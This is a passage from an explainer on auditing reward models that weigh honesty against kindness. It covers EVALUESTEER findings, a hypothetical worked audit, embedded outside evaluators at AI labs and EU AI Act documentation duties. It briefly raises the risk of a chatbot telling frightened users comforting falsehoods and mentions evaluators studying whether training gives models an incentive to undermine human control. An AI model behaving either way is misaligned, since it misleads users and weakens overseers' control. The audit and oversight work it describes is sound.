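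Wang, Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a chatbot. For every quality, the reward models' accuracy on the hard version correlated with the chatbots' results on that quality at more than 0.8. They conclude that reward models struggle to capture several qualities at once, because none of the public models ranked near the top on all six. The constant answers weaken this conclusion, because a classifier that ignores the response can outrank one that uses it.

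### Following a user's stated values

Weights that depend on the prompt should help a reward model adapt to different users. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well existing models adapt. They created 288 user profiles by combining answers to the World Values Survey with preferences for certain styles, such as warm or cold. A full profile has about 200 statements about values and four about style, most of them irrelevant to any one question. They then generated pairs of responses that differ in the values they express, in style or in both, for a total of 165,888 comparisons.

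The researchers tested two Skywork reward models and four general language models acting as judges. The best accuracy was about 75% with the full profile, up from 42% with no profile. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under this condition. Even so, the drop to 75% suggests that the models have trouble picking out the relevant statements from a long profile.

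When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the one that matched the style 33 percentage points more often on average. Without a profile, they tended to prefer cold, formal responses to warm ones, and most of them preferred longer responses.

Such failures would be easier to diagnose in a model with visible weights, such as ArmoRM, which Ghate and colleagues didn't test. Suppose a profile includes the statement "I want the truth even if it hurts" among 200 others. If adding that statement doesn't change the weights, the weighting network may have failed to detect it. If the weight on honesty rises but the verdict doesn't change, the problem is more likely in the heads.

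### A worked audit: honesty against kindness

Buyl and colleagues illustrate their argument with a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer urges the user to see a doctor and mentions a brain tumour, while another promises that the user is healthy. An auditor could use a similar question to find out how a reward model trades honesty against kindness.

ArmoRM would be a poor choice for this audit. It has heads for honesty and truthfulness but none for kindness, so a preference for gentle answers would have to come from other heads, such as helpfulness. No weight would show the trade-off. The following numbers are for a hypothetical model with three labelled heads, which scores three answers to the same question:

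| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and blunt | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B: comforting but misleading | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C: accurate and gentle | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Answer C contains the same facts as answer A. Without it, the audit would treat honesty and kindness as opposites, which they often aren't.

An audit first checks whether each head measures the value it is named after. In this example, the honesty head scores C 0.10 lower than A although only the tone differs, so it seems to reward bluntness as well as honesty. Answer B is also gentle, so perhaps a third of the 0.30 gap in honesty scores between A and B comes from tone.

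The auditor should repeat this comparison on many questions and compare each head's scores with new human ratings of the quality it is meant to measure. Doctors should probably rate the medical answers, since other people may not notice when one is misleading. The honesty head should predict honesty ratings better than it predicts kindness or helpfulness ratings, and better than the other heads do. Some of the answers have to be honest but unhelpful, or kind but dishonest, because otherwise a head that measures how good an answer is overall could pass every test.

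These checks would catch a mislabelled head, or one that partly measures something else, but not an error that the new raters share with the original ones, such as mistaking a confident tone for honesty. They also provide little evidence about answers unlike those in the test, which a chatbot may start to write once it is trained against the reward model.

### Changing one feature of the prompt

The auditor then records the weights for versions of the question that differ in one feature:

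| Version of the question | Honesty | Kindness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Five rewordings with the same meaning | 0.48–0.53 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.27–0.32 |
| "I'm a nurse" added | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| "I'm really busy" added | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| "I'm really scared" added | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Adding "I'm really scared" doubles the weight on kindness, which changes it much more than rewording the question does. The control sentence, about being busy, makes the question longer and more personal in much the same way but has almost no effect, so the change is probably due to the fear.

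One question isn't enough to establish a pattern, so the auditor could add the same sentences to 50 medical questions and 50 about something harmless, like a noisy car. If expressing fear changed the weights equally in both sets, the network would be responding to the user's emotion rather than to anything medical.

This method can reveal that the model treats frightened people differently, which the developer may not have known, but it misses the effect of any feature that nobody thought to vary. It also doesn't show that people's preferences required this difference, because very different weights can fit the same training data. If the developer allows it, the auditor should retrain the weighting network from several random starting points and check whether fear has the same effect each time.

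### Finding out what decided the verdict

The next step is to find out whether the new weights change which answer wins. For the original question, answer A leads answer B by 0.30 on honesty and 0.10 on helpfulness, and trails by 0.50 on kindness. Its overall lead is

$$0.50 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times (-0.50) + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.08$$

The heads' scores may also change when the user is scared. Suppose A now trails by 0.60 on kindness, while the other two gaps stay the same. The auditor can calculate A's lead for every combination of weights and scores:

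| | Scores from the original question | Scores from the scared user's question |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the original question | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Weights from the scared user's question | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The new weights reverse the verdict with either set of scores, while the new scores don't reverse it with the old weights. So the weighting network makes the model prefer the misleading answer. An auditor couldn't conclude this from the total scores alone, which show only that the lead changed from +0.08 to −0.11.

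The contributions to the last figure are +0.105 from honesty, −0.240 from kindness and +0.025 from helpfulness. If the auditor removes the kindness head, A wins by 0.13, but removing either of the others leaves B ahead. The auditor can also lower the weight on kindness gradually and raise the other two in proportion. A wins once the weight on kindness falls below about 0.27, so a modest correction would reverse the ranking of this pair.

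Such a correction may not be needed, though. With the scores in the table, C beats both A and B under either set of weights. A chatbot that can write answers like C will get its highest reward for being accurate and gentle, even when kindness has a weight of 0.40. The preference for B over A matters more if the chatbot seldom writes answers like C. An auditor could test this by having the chatbot write 16 answers to each question and checking which one the reward model scores highest.

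All these calculations depend on the heads measuring the values they are named for. If a third of the gap in honesty scores reflects tone, then 0.035 of honesty's 0.105 contribution is a reward for being blunt. Removal tests can also miss a head's influence when another head duplicates it.

### Comparing the results with stated priorities

Suppose the developer has said that accuracy comes before comfort in medical answers. To test whether the reward model follows this priority, the auditor could collect 200 pairs of answers in which doctors agree that one is accurate but blunt and the other is comforting but misleading. Each pair would come with two versions of the question, one worded neutrally and one in which the user sounds frightened.

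If the accurate answer won 90% of the neutral comparisons and 60% of the frightened ones, the formula from Buyl and colleagues would give honesty a priority 2.2 higher than kindness in the neutral set, but only 0.4 higher in the frightened set. The accurate answer would win 75% of all comparisons, which looks acceptable and hides the drop. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point drop.

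The auditor should calculate the same percentages for the human preferences in the training data. If annotators also chose the comforting answer for 40% of frightened users, the reward model learned their priorities correctly, and the developer has to decide whether to follow the annotators or the policy. If annotators nearly always chose the accurate answer, something went wrong in training.

A vague policy is hard to test. "Accuracy comes before comfort" could mean that accuracy usually wins or that it always does. A weighted sum can't guarantee that accuracy always wins, because a gain in kindness can offset a loss of honesty, however serious that loss is for the patient. A developer who wants an absolute rule needs another mechanism, such as rejecting every answer whose honesty score is below a threshold.

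Finally, the auditor should compare the reward model with the chatbot itself, since their priorities may differ. A reward model could pass every other test and still produce a chatbot that tells frightened people what they want to hear. To check for this, the auditor should give the chatbot the same questions, in both neutral and frightened wording, and have doctors rate the answers.

### What outside evaluators can inspect

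Nearly all of this requires access to the reward model, which isn't part of the chatbot that a company releases. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. At that stage an evaluator can study the chatbot's answers but not the reward scores that shaped them.

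Two leading companies began to give outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, including some information about training, so it is giving evaluators deep access and having them publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators with this kind of access might be able to examine a reward model, though the public could still see only part of what they found.

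OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI under agreed limits on access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, including whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. Studying that could well involve the reward signal, but the four areas don't include how ordinary values such as honesty and kindness are weighed.

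Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so the review covers the tests rather than the rewards. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

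### What European law requires developers to document

The European Union's AI Act comes close to this subject in *Annex XI* (2024), which lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose AI models must keep. As adopted, the annex requires developers to describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them. They must also state the goal of the model's optimisation and, where it applies, explain how much the different "parameters" matter.

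This wording could cover a reward model. Reinforcement learning optimises a chatbot for the reward model's score, so a full answer would explain how that score is calculated, including any weights. But the provision doesn't mention reward models, heads or weights, so a developer could argue that "helpful, honest and harmless responses" is a sufficient description. It's also unclear whether "parameters" means the numbers inside the model or the factors in the optimisation. Developers have further latitude because the opening of the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

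The documentation isn't public either. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, developers must provide it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, with some exceptions for open-source models. Companies that build products on someone else's model get different documents. The development details listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex XII* (2024) cover integration, inputs and outputs, and training data, but not what the model is designed to optimise for. So a hospital that bought a medical chatbot couldn't use this list to find out how its supplier weighed honesty against kindness.

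A code of practice published by the European Commission (2025) turns these duties into commitments that companies can sign. Signatories promise to document each model and keep the documentation up to date. An official who wanted to know about value weighting could request the Annex XI documentation and then ask how many scores the reward model combines, whether the weights depend on the prompt, and whether the developer has tested what happens to the weights when a user is frightened.

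### What developers have disclosed

No leading AI laboratory appears to have published a weighting network that it uses to train its main chatbots. A few companies have disclosed simpler rules. Meta described how it chose between the helpfulness and safety scores for Llama 2, and NVIDIA published the fixed weights from its HelpSteer2 project. Few major industry or nonprofit labs had openly released a reward model by early 2025. Christian and colleagues wrote at the time that none had, but NVIDIA had released several.

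For now, outsiders can audit prompt-dependent weights only in research models. The results can still matter beyond research, because other developers use these models to create training data. SimPO is a method of training chatbots on preference pairs, and its team used ArmoRM to create the pairs for some of the chatbots it released in 2024. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote five responses and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in the pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

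ArmoRM's weights therefore influenced what those chatbots learned, even though the finished chatbots contain no reward model. Both ArmoRM and the preference pairs are public, so an auditor could recalculate each head's contribution to every pair and look for medical questions on which the preferred response had the lower honesty score.
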